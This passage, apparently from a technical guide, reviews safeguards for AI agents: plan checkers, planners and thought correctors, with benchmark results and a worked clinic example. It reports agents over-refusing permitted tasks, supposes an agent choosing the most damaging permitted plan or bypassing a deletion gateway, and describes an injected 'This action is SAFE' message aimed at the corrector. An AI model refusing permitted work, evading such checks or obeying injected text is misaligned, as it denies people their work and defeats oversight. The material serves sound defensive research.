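Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plan RoboGuard outputs always satisfies the safety specification as written, whatever plan the agent proposed. The proof can't show that the specification includes everything that matters, or that the map is accurate.

A case may need a rule that nobody has written. Suppose the law requires the clinic to keep children's records until the patients are adults, but the clinic's planner has no such rule. It would then delete a nine-year-old's records as soon as they are 731 days old. *SafeMind* shows how much protection drops outside the cases that rule-writers had in mind. Its agent was safe on 58.6% of dangerous instructions when its knowledge base was drawn from such instructions, but on only 32.4% when a knowledge base of the same size was drawn from tasks about the order of steps.

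Translation can also go wrong. "Two years" became "730 days" in the clinic's rule, but two years that include a 29 February last 731 days, so the planner would release some files a day early. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, skipping the expert's check reduced obedience to the room rules from 100% to 84%, and task completion from 98% to 76%. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the household robot. Their abstract reports a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which would mean that the rules rarely stopped a safe action but missed nearly three in ten dangerous ones. (One of their tables gives 95.6% as the share of dangerous cases caught, which contradicts the 71.0% recall.) A language model can draft the rules, but someone who understands them should approve each one.

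A correct rule also fails if it relies on wrong facts. Yang and colleagues assume perfect information about the robot's surroundings, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would lead to unsafe actions. The clinic's planner should therefore read a file's status directly from the register and never rely on the agent's report of it. It should also distinguish "no hold" from "no answer", so the entry for `delete_file` requires the status "clear", and every deletion fails if the register is offline.

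A planner's facts can also be wrong after an action. Xu and colleagues stress that running an action doesn't prove that the world changed as intended. If a planner records a file as archived because the copy command ran, it may then delete the only good copy. It should open the archived file and compare it with the original before recording it as archived.

Stricter rules make the agent less flexible. An agent might realise that compressing the old files would free enough space without deleting anything, but it can't compress them if the planner has no `compress_file` action. AgentSpec's rule about pouring water relies on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant on the list but not a flower bed that somebody forgot to add. The deployer can add actions and exceptions, but each one needs its own preconditions and effects, and a very general action such as `run_script`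 would remove most of the protection.

The hardest problem is that the agent can choose a harmful plan from among those the rules permit. Suppose the clinic asks the agent to free 50 gigabytes. The agent could delete duplicate files or the only copies of patients' old scans, and all of these files are over 730 days old and free of holds. Both plans satisfy the rules, so the choice between them depends on reasoning that nobody can see. An agent with a harmful goal could search for the most damaging plan that still passes.

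The clinic can let the planner make this choice. In LLM+P's robot demonstration, the classical planner minimised the distance a robot travelled while tidying a home, and found a route of length 22 where GPT-4 alone chose one of length 31. The clinic could similarly assign a high penalty to deleting a file that has no other copy, and have the planner free the space with the lowest total penalty. This leaves the agent less room to choose badly, but somebody has to work out the penalties.

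### What a corrector adds

The planner never evaluates the reasons the agent gives for its steps, but a corrector can read them. They are most useful where no rule applies. In the 50-gigabyte task, the agent might write, "I will delete these scans because they are old and nobody will need them." The deletion passes the planner's checks. A corrector could change the reason to, "These scans are old, but I don't know whether the clinic has other copies, so I will ask the records manager first." The agent then submits a new plan, which goes through all the planner's checks.

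The planner decides after the corrector and ignores the text, so that a persuasive reason for deleting a held file makes no difference. The corrector can steer the agent away from a permitted step, but it must not be able to approve a forbidden one.

A written reason is still a proxy thought, so the deployer should run an edit test on it. If editing the reason has little effect, the planner can hold any step whose reason the corrector wanted to change and pass the step to a person. This will interrupt some steps needlessly, so it is best suited to irreversible ones.

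A corrector could also work on the checker's reasoning. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped RoboGuard's rule-writing model from reasoning step by step, attacks succeeded 12.8% of the time instead of 4.3%, so the quality of that reasoning affects safety. The deployer chooses this model and can pick one whose reasoning is readable and editable, even if the agent's is hidden. A corrector could then add details that RoboGuard's model sometimes missed, such as that a hammer can be a weapon. Ravichandran and colleagues didn't test such corrections.

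Corrections that recur should become rules. If the corrector often reminds the agent to check for other copies, the clinic can add `copy_exists(file)` to the preconditions of `delete_file`. The planner will then enforce the check on every deletion, even when the agent gives a reassuring reason for deleting the file.

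## Choosing, running and judging a deployment

Correctors, plan checks and planners all take time and sometimes interfere with safe work. A deployer has to decide which of them an agent needs and then find out whether they work. The choice depends mostly on the deployer's access to the agent, whether anyone can undo the agent's mistakes, and how well a set of written rules can capture what the agent must avoid.

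### From access to a choice

1. Test whether the deployer can read, pause and replace. If it can replace the reasoning, use ordinary thought correction. If it can only obtain a proxy thought, run the edit test, and keep a corrector only if its edits change the actions.
2. If the deployer can't pause the agent, take away the agent's permission to do anything irreversible.
3. Make mistakes reversible where that is cheap. The clinic could move deleted files to a locked store and destroy them after 90 days.
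4. Sort the agent's remaining actions with this table.

| | Written rules cover the risk | The risk needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo a mistake | Check the plan against the rules and return violations as feedback | Correct the proxy thought, or have a guard model give feedback |
| Nobody can undo a mistake | Give a structured planner the only credentials | Have a guard model check the plan and a person approve the step |

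Access to the agent is the first thing to consider because it limits which correctors can be used. Whether the agent's actions can be undone matters more than the rules because it determines how much harm a missed unsafe thought can do. A corrector that misses one unsafe thought in twenty may be good enough for an agent that renames files, but not for one that permanently deletes them.

Most agents have actions in several cells, so most deployments use a combination. The procedure follows from the arguments and tests described above, but it has not itself been tested, so a deployer still has to measure how the result performs.

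### The clinic, the screen and the kitchen

The clinic's agent runs on a closed model. The clinic can read a thought field that the agent must fill in, and it can hold every tool call, but it can send corrections only as new messages. Deletion is permanent and the rule about legal holds fits on one line, so deletion goes through a planner that has the only credentials for it. Renaming and moving files needs only a plan check with feedback. Destroying old scans when the drive is full is also permanent, but choosing which ones to destroy takes judgement, so a corrector reads the agent's reason and the records manager approves the list. With the 90-day store in place, the manager could review a week's deletions together.

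Suppose the clinic also uses a computer-use agent to fill in forms on insurers' websites. If the clinic hosts the agent itself, a corrector that reads screenshots can rewrite the agent's thoughts. If the agent is a commercial product, the clinic can't access its thoughts and has to restrict what the agent's account can do. A rule about outcomes, such as "send patient data only to these four insurers", is much easier to write than a rule about screens, such as "ignore fake warnings", and a filter on outgoing traffic can enforce it regardless of the agent's reasoning.

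A household robot that turns camera images straight into movements produces no text for a corrector to read. The deployer can put a planner above it that accepts only typed actions, such as `carry(pan)`. The motor controller should enforce limits on speed and force near people, which doesn't require a language model. Hazards that nobody has written down require judgement, and injuries such as burns can't be undone, so the robot should ask a person before any unfamiliar action involving heat, blades or living things.

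Jiang and colleagues suggest that Thought-Aligner is fast enough for robots, but they did not test it on any. Its larger version takes 0.11 seconds per correction. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 11 centimetres in that time, and three metres while the agent spends three seconds choosing a new action. A corrector can therefore work between movements, but it is too slow for an emergency stop.

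### Matched tasks that separate caution from inability

The procedure relies on correctors and guards that let permitted work through, and most tests measure this badly. When an agent fails a permitted task, a helpfulness rate doesn't reveal whether the agent was unable to do it or wrongly took it for something dangerous. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, built a test that separates the two. (This isn't the team that built the robot monitor.)

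They start from a harmful task and write three variants of it with the same tools and much the same steps. One set concerns a $50,000 invoice:

| Type | Looks | Is | The request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-Benign | Routine | Permitted | Add a mock invoice to a budget log in a test area |
| Hard-Benign | Risky | Permitted | "Inject" a fabricated invoice into a log in a sealed test area |
| Covert-Malicious | Routine | Forbidden | "Adjust" the invoice before an audit and upload the log to the company's financial system |
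| Harmful-Source | Risky | Forbidden | Add a falsified invoice to the company's log to mislead auditors |

An agent that completes the easy version and refuses the hard one has the ability but lacks the judgement. The benchmark has 1,000 such sets, or 4,000 tasks. Language models simulate the tools and score the runs on ToolEmu's scale, but refusing a forbidden task can count as helpful.

Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and agent software. Some of the results were:

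| % | Hard-Benign tasks completed | Covert-Malicious tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 66.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of the hard permitted tasks, so a model of this size can do the work, and most of the ordinary version's failures were probably refusals. The surrounding software also matters. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of these tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep using tools until the job is finished.

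These rates probably overstate how often an agent would refuse ordinary staff. One Hard-Benign request is worded as an instruction to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system and "exploit" a student's achievements, but the task is only a notice praising her. Reviewers judged the wording natural in 99.7% of the sets, but few people at a clinic would write like that.

### A corrector that also fixes refusals

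Yang and colleagues then trained a corrector from Qwen3-14B. It works at the same point in the loop as Thought-Aligner and also receives the names of the agent's tools. Its training examples include safe thoughts to copy and unsafe thoughts to fix. The main difference from Thought-Aligner is that they also include thoughts that wrongly refuse permitted work, each paired with a thought that resumes the work.

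The corrector raised completion of Hard-Benign tasks in all ten combinations, by 18.2 points on average. Safety on Covert-Malicious tasks rose by 5.4 points on average, though it fell slightly in two combinations. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the corrector reversed both of the agent's mistakes about the student. On its own, the agent refused to publish the praise but published a piece mocking her with cultural stereotypes, because that request was presented as a creative writing exercise. With the corrector, it published the praise and refused the mockery after looking up some records.

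GPT-5.5 improved from 28.7% to 57.8% on the hard permitted tasks, and its safety on the covert ones stayed at 99.5%. But its safety over all 4,000 tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. If every run was scored, the number of unsafe runs rose from about 24 to about 180.

Since the covert tasks didn't change, the fall came from the other three types. There is a fairly harmless explanation. An agent that refuses makes no tool calls and so scores as safe, and once the corrector gets it working again, some of its calls go wrong. It's also possible that the corrector talked GPT-5.5 out of refusing openly harmful requests, which would be much worse. The overall figure can't distinguish these, so a deployer who repeats the test should report safety for each type of task. (GPT-5.5 inside OpenClaw showed no such fall. Its safety over all tasks went from 99.2% to 99.3%.)

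The test favours the corrector because the corrector's training tasks came from the same kind of four-way sets as the benchmark. No set appears in both, but the corrector may have learned the style of the alarming wording. The scoring of completed work is also rough. Judge and human scores for helpfulness were within one point of each other 91.0% of the time, but a 1 fails and a 2 passes, so scores one point apart can give opposite results. When several people scored the same run for helpfulness, they gave the same score only 49.6% of the time.

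### Where the thoughts came from

A deployer with a closed model needs to know what text the corrector was editing. In the OpenClaw tests, described in the appendix on agent software, it edited a proxy thought, which is a short visible thought that GPT-5.5 writes before each action. The corrector raised completion of the hard permitted tasks from 36.6% to 50.3%, while safety on the covert tasks fell from 99.5% to 98.8%.

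For the other closed models, AgentBoundary doesn't explain how the researchers obtained the thoughts. OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, so the thoughts from GPT-5.5 were presumably proxies too. If so, these results are much better evidence than the o3 test that correcting a proxy can change a closed model's behavior. They don't show how much private reasoning GPT-5.5 did before or after each correction. A deployer who used the same method with a different kind of proxy might also get a different result.

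### Why an untrained corrector belongs in the test

Adding any corrector puts another model's text into the context and gives the agent a second chance to choose its action. Either change could turn a refusal into a completed task, even if the corrector had learned nothing about safety. Yang and colleagues therefore also ran an untrained corrector in the same position. Each cell in this table gives the share of Hard-Benign tasks completed, then the share of Covert-Malicious tasks handled safely.

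| % | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-Nano-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 28.7 / 99.5 | 36.6 / 91.2 | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.5 / 83.5 |
| Untrained corrector | 46.7 / 87.6 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 41.9 / 83.9 |
| Thought-Aligner-7B | 32.6 / 99.7 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 37.3 / 88.7 |
| GuardAgent | 18.2 / 99.9 | 36.4 / 98.9 | 26.0 / 94.6 | 26.8 / 91.9 |
| Trained corrector | 57.8 / 99.5 | 58.9 / 95.9 | 55.6 / 97.0 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

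GPT-5.5 gained 29.1 points with the trained corrector and 18.0 with the untrained one. Gemini gained 22.3 and 19.8 points, respectively. Without the untrained corrector as a control, a reader would credit training with the whole gain. Training did prevent a loss of safety for GPT-5.5, whose safety on covert tasks fell by 11.9 points with the untrained corrector but didn't fall with the trained one.

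Another useful control would be a corrector that returns every thought unchanged while the agent still chooses its action again. This would show how much of the effect comes from the second choice alone.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ToolEmu with a Llama-3.3-70B agent. They used four large general models as correctors without training them for the job. The agent was safe in 51.4% of cases with no corrector, 49.3% with DeepSeek-R1, 72.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 (the best of the four), and 93.1% with Thought-Aligner-7B. The four large models had written Thought-Aligner's training data, so a model that can write good corrections as training examples won't necessarily be good at correcting an agent as it runs.

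GuardAgent, which writes code to allow or block each action, completed fewer hard permitted tasks than either the trained or the untrained corrector on all four models. With GPT-5.5 it did worse than no defence at all, which makes sense because a gate like this can't help an agent that has refused before calling any tool. On the covert tasks, GuardAgent was the safest option for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, while the trained corrector was safer for the other two models. A deployer who cares only about blocking could reasonably choose the gate, but if staff need sensitive, legitimate work done, the deployer would also need something that repairs refusals.

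### MirrorGuard's simulated training

AgentBoundary's agents call tools by name. For agents that work through a screen, the fullest test is MirrorGuard (Zhang et al., January 2026). Its corrector required examples of dangerous behaviour on a computer. Collecting those on real machines would mean wiping and restoring disks thousands of times, so Zhang and colleagues built a text-based simulator instead.

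The simulator keeps a structured record of every open window and file. When the simulated agent acts, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp works out the consequence and updates the record. Ordinary code then turns the record into a description of the screen. The record keeps deleted files from reappearing, which can happen when a language model generates each screen from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues used 34 common applications to generate 1,288 risky tasks, each hidden inside a plausible workflow of several steps. The same DeepSeek model labelled each thought as safe or unsafe and wrote the corrections. The final set had 14,849 unsafe thoughts with corrections and 9,534 safe ones to copy. They used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter corrector, which took about two and a half hours on four processors. The corrector accepts images and works from screenshots, although it was fine-tuned only on text.

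With the corrector, UI-TARS's unsafe rate fell from 66.5% to 13.0% on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risks to computer-use agents. GuardAgent reduced the rate only to 53.9%, and Thought-Aligner to 50.6%. The judge was again DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so the corrector may have learned that model's criteria for safety. Zhang and colleagues also report the unsafe rate under fixed rules that detect specific forbidden events, and that rate fell from 36.0% to 7.3%. Both measures show a drop of about 80%, so the judge's criteria are unlikely to explain the result.

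On three categories of risk, UI-TARS was unsafe in 20.4% of cases with a corrector trained using the simulator, and in 76.0% with one trained on stories DeepSeek generated without it. A version given text descriptions instead of screenshots failed every test that involved sending code to GitHub. The full corrector still failed 41.2% of those tests according to the judge, but none according to the fixed rules. A clinic that lets an agent publish files should scan them for patient data with a separate program instead of relying on the corrector.

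### Refusals on 39 screen-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran six agents on 39 harmless computer tasks to measure how often the defence interfered needlessly. The false refusal rate is the share of tasks in which it did so.

| Average over six agents, % | False refusals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Thought-Aligner | 62.4 | 6.5 |
| GuardAgent | 22.2 | 5.1 |
| Untrained 72-billion-parameter corrector | 8.1 | 4.7 |
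| MirrorGuard | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Thought-Aligner learned from agents that call tools, but here it received another model's descriptions of screens. The two papers share several authors, so a rival's careless set-up can't explain the result. The result is a strong reason to test a corrector on a new kind of agent before using it there.

The completion rates make these results harder to interpret, because Thought-Aligner had by far the most false refusals but also the highest completion rate. With GPT-4.1, it reportedly refused 94.9% of the 39 tasks, which leaves two, yet the agent completed 10.3%, which is four. Zhang and colleagues define a false refusal as an intervention that makes the task fail at once, so the two figures can't both be right for the same set of runs.

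They also claim that MirrorGuard improves utility 4.3 times over GuardAgent, but that number is the ratio of the two defences' false refusal rates. Agents completed the same amount of work under either defence. The agents were so weak that this test can't show how much a corrector reduces task completion, so a deployer with a newer agent should measure completion with and without the corrector.

### The claim about commercial products

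Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial agent products don't give outsiders the access that MirrorGuard needs. They argue that MirrorGuard would still protect such products, because it worked with six models and two kinds of agent.

The results with the six agents show that the corrector doesn't depend on one model's way of writing. But in all six, the researchers could read the agent's thought and replace it. Opaque commercial products don't allow this access, which the corrector needs. More successes with open access can't show that a correction works when the agent never receives it.

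The claim could still hold for a vendor that installed MirrorGuard inside its own product. But a product that reasons privately before writing its thought could behave differently from the agents in the test, so the vendor would need to run the edit test on the real product and publish the results. Until a vendor does this, a clinic that buys a closed product should plan as if the product had no thought correction.

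### What a second call costs

Jiang and colleagues advertise low delay, and 0.11 seconds is indeed short. GPT-4.1 took 1.48 seconds in the same role and DeepSeek-R1 took 12.25. But regeneration adds a second call to the agent at every step. For a task of 40 steps, at 3 seconds a call, the agent alone takes

$$40 \times 3 = 120 \text{ seconds.}$$

With correction, it takes

$$40 \times (3 + 0.11 + 3) = 244.4 \text{ seconds.}$$

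The time roughly doubles, and the corrector accounts for only 4.4 seconds of the increase. The bill for the agent's model may also nearly double. On a closed model, the second call may start another round of private reasoning, which would make it slower than the first.

Most of this can be avoided by running the draft action without requesting another when the corrector returns a thought unchanged, since the action still follows from that thought. Yang and colleagues do this in OpenClaw, apparently only at the first step. If a deployer did it at every step and the corrector changed 3% of thoughts, the same task would take about 128 seconds. The saving disappears if the corrector keeps making small wording changes, so copying safe thoughts exactly saves money as well as preserving the agent's plan.

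A deployer who hosts the model can go further and stop generation as soon as the model has written the thought. The agent then produces one thought and one action per step, as it would without a corrector.

### When most corrections are wrong

Because unsafe thoughts are rare in ordinary work, even an accurate corrector is wrong more often than you would expect from its scores. Jiang and colleagues report that Thought-Aligner-7B changes 95.7% of unsafe thoughts (its recall) and that 96.3% of its changes are to unsafe thoughts (its precision).

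Suppose the clinic's agent takes 10,000 steps, 1% of its thoughts are unsafe, and the corrector wrongly changes 2% of the safe ones.

| | 100 unsafe thoughts | 9,900 safe thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | About 96 | 198 |
| Left alone | About 4 | 9,702 |

The corrector makes about 294 changes, and only about 96 of them are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{95.7}{95.7 + 198} \approx 33\%$$

Two in three corrections are false. In a task of 40 safe steps, the chance of at least one false correction is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. To reach a precision of 96.3% in this setting, the corrector can change at most about one safe thought in 2,700.

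The 2% is an assumption, because the real rate can't be calculated from the published precision. Jiang and colleagues say they drew their 1,000 validation examples from the pairs in which an unsafe thought has a correction. Every change would then fall on an unsafe thought, so precision would have to be 100%. They report 96.3%, so either the set also contained safe thoughts that the paper doesn't mention, or the figure measures something else. Their F1 score also suggests this. A precision of 96.3% and a recall of 95.7% should give an F1 of 96.0%, but they report 96.3%, which could happen if they averaged the scores over safe and unsafe thoughts.

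Even a correct precision figure would apply only to the mix of safe and unsafe thoughts in the test. If half of the 1,000 thoughts were safe, a precision of 96.3% would imply that the corrector changed about 3.7% of the safe ones. At the clinic, that rate would produce about 364 false corrections in 10,000 steps, and precision would drop to 21%. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the high figure that false corrections are rare, but their data, as they describe it, can't support that conclusion.

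The harm from false corrections depends on what they lead to. If each one triggers an unnecessary six-second lookup, 198 of them take about 20 minutes. If each one takes two minutes of a person's time, the total is more than six and a half hours. If they make the agent abandon the task, the clinic will probably switch the corrector off.

The clinic can measure how often the corrector changes safe thoughts before relying on it. For a few weeks, the software runs the corrector on every thought and records the result, but the agent continues with its original thought and the planner still guards the deletions. Staff then label a random sample of the thoughts as safe or unsafe. If the corrector changed none of 300 safe thoughts, the true rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe thoughts with no changes. A random sample will contain too few unsafe thoughts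 to measure recall, so the clinic has to plant some, for example by placing test files under test holds.

### What to log

The record of each step has to let someone reconstruct what the agent proposed, what changed and why. It should include:

- the thought before and after correction, with a note of whether it was raw reasoning, a required field or a summary
- the draft action, the action that ran, and its result as the affected system recorded it
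- every rule that failed, and the facts behind each decision with the time the software read them
- the versions of the agent's model, the corrector, the prompts and the rules
- any decision by a person, with the information that person saw

Further fields could come from AgentBoundary's task records: who authorised the action, who owns the data, where it came from, who will receive it, and whether it leaves the organisation. Whether an action is permitted depends on these facts, and they are hard to recover afterwards.

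Labelling the source of the thought keeps reviewers from mistaking a corrected proxy for the agent's real reasoning. The log will also contain patients' details, so the clinic needs to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

### Signs of failure

Some problems show up as a change in how often the corrector alters the agent's thoughts. If it normally alters 3% of them and suddenly alters 12%, the provider may have updated the model, and the new version may phrase its thoughts in a way that the corrector doesn't recognise. A fall to almost zero could mean that the agent has become safer or that its thoughts have become bland. Running a set of planted cases every week helps to distinguish these explanations.

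Others need a comparison between two parts of the log:

| What the log shows | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Thoughts change but actions don't | The agent ignores the corrections |
| The planner rejects many steps that the corrector left alone | The corrector is missing unsafe thoughts |
| The drive records deletions that the gateway doesn't | The agent has found a way round the gateway |
| The agent completes routine tasks but refuses sensitive permitted ones | Over-refusal |
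| The agent proposes the same rejected step again and again | The feedback doesn't tell the agent how to fix its plan |

Deletions that bypass the gateway call for an immediate stop. The clinic should withdraw the agent's access first and investigate afterwards.

Attackers may also target the corrector. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 30 tasks by injecting a message that began "This action is SAFE" and told the corrector not to intervene. The untrained corrector's unsafe rate rose from 33% to 63%, while MirrorGuard's rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, a difference of one task. This is encouraging, but the test used a single crude message, and an attacker who could try many wordings might do better. It is therefore worth raising an alert when text from emails or web pages addresses the corrector directly.

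Changing the agent's model, prompt or tools can alter how it responds to corrections, so each change calls for a new edit test and another run of the planted cases.

### When to hand over to a person

MirrorGuard's training data gives the corrector four ways to respond to a risk. The corrector can refuse a harmful request, ask for confirmation before a risky change to the system, block private data from leaving, or hand over to a person when a site requires proof that a human is present. The handover matters because an agent that solves a login check for a user removes a safeguard that another organisation relies on.

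The clinic's agent should also stop and ask when:

- a step is irreversible and no written rule covers it
- the hold register is offline, or two records contradict each other
- the corrector wants to change the reason for an irreversible step that the planner would allow
- the agent has failed to repair its plan three times

The person needs to see the proposed action, exactly what it would change, the facts behind it and the reason for the handover. The action does not run if nobody answers.

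Handing over every correction would overwhelm the staff. If irreversible steps made up 5% of the agent's work and corrections were spread evenly across that work, about 15 of the 294 corrections in the earlier example would concern irreversible steps. A records manager can review 15 cases properly, but would soon start approving without reading if given all 294, two-thirds of which are false.

Yang and colleagues say that their benchmark results don't establish that an agent is ready for use, and that serious applications need human oversight and tests in their own field. For the clinic, that means starting with a copy of the drive, then letting the agent propose deletions that the records manager carries out, and only then giving the planner the credentials to delete. The manager's decisions in the middle stage also provide labelled cases from the clinic's own work, which no benchmark contains.
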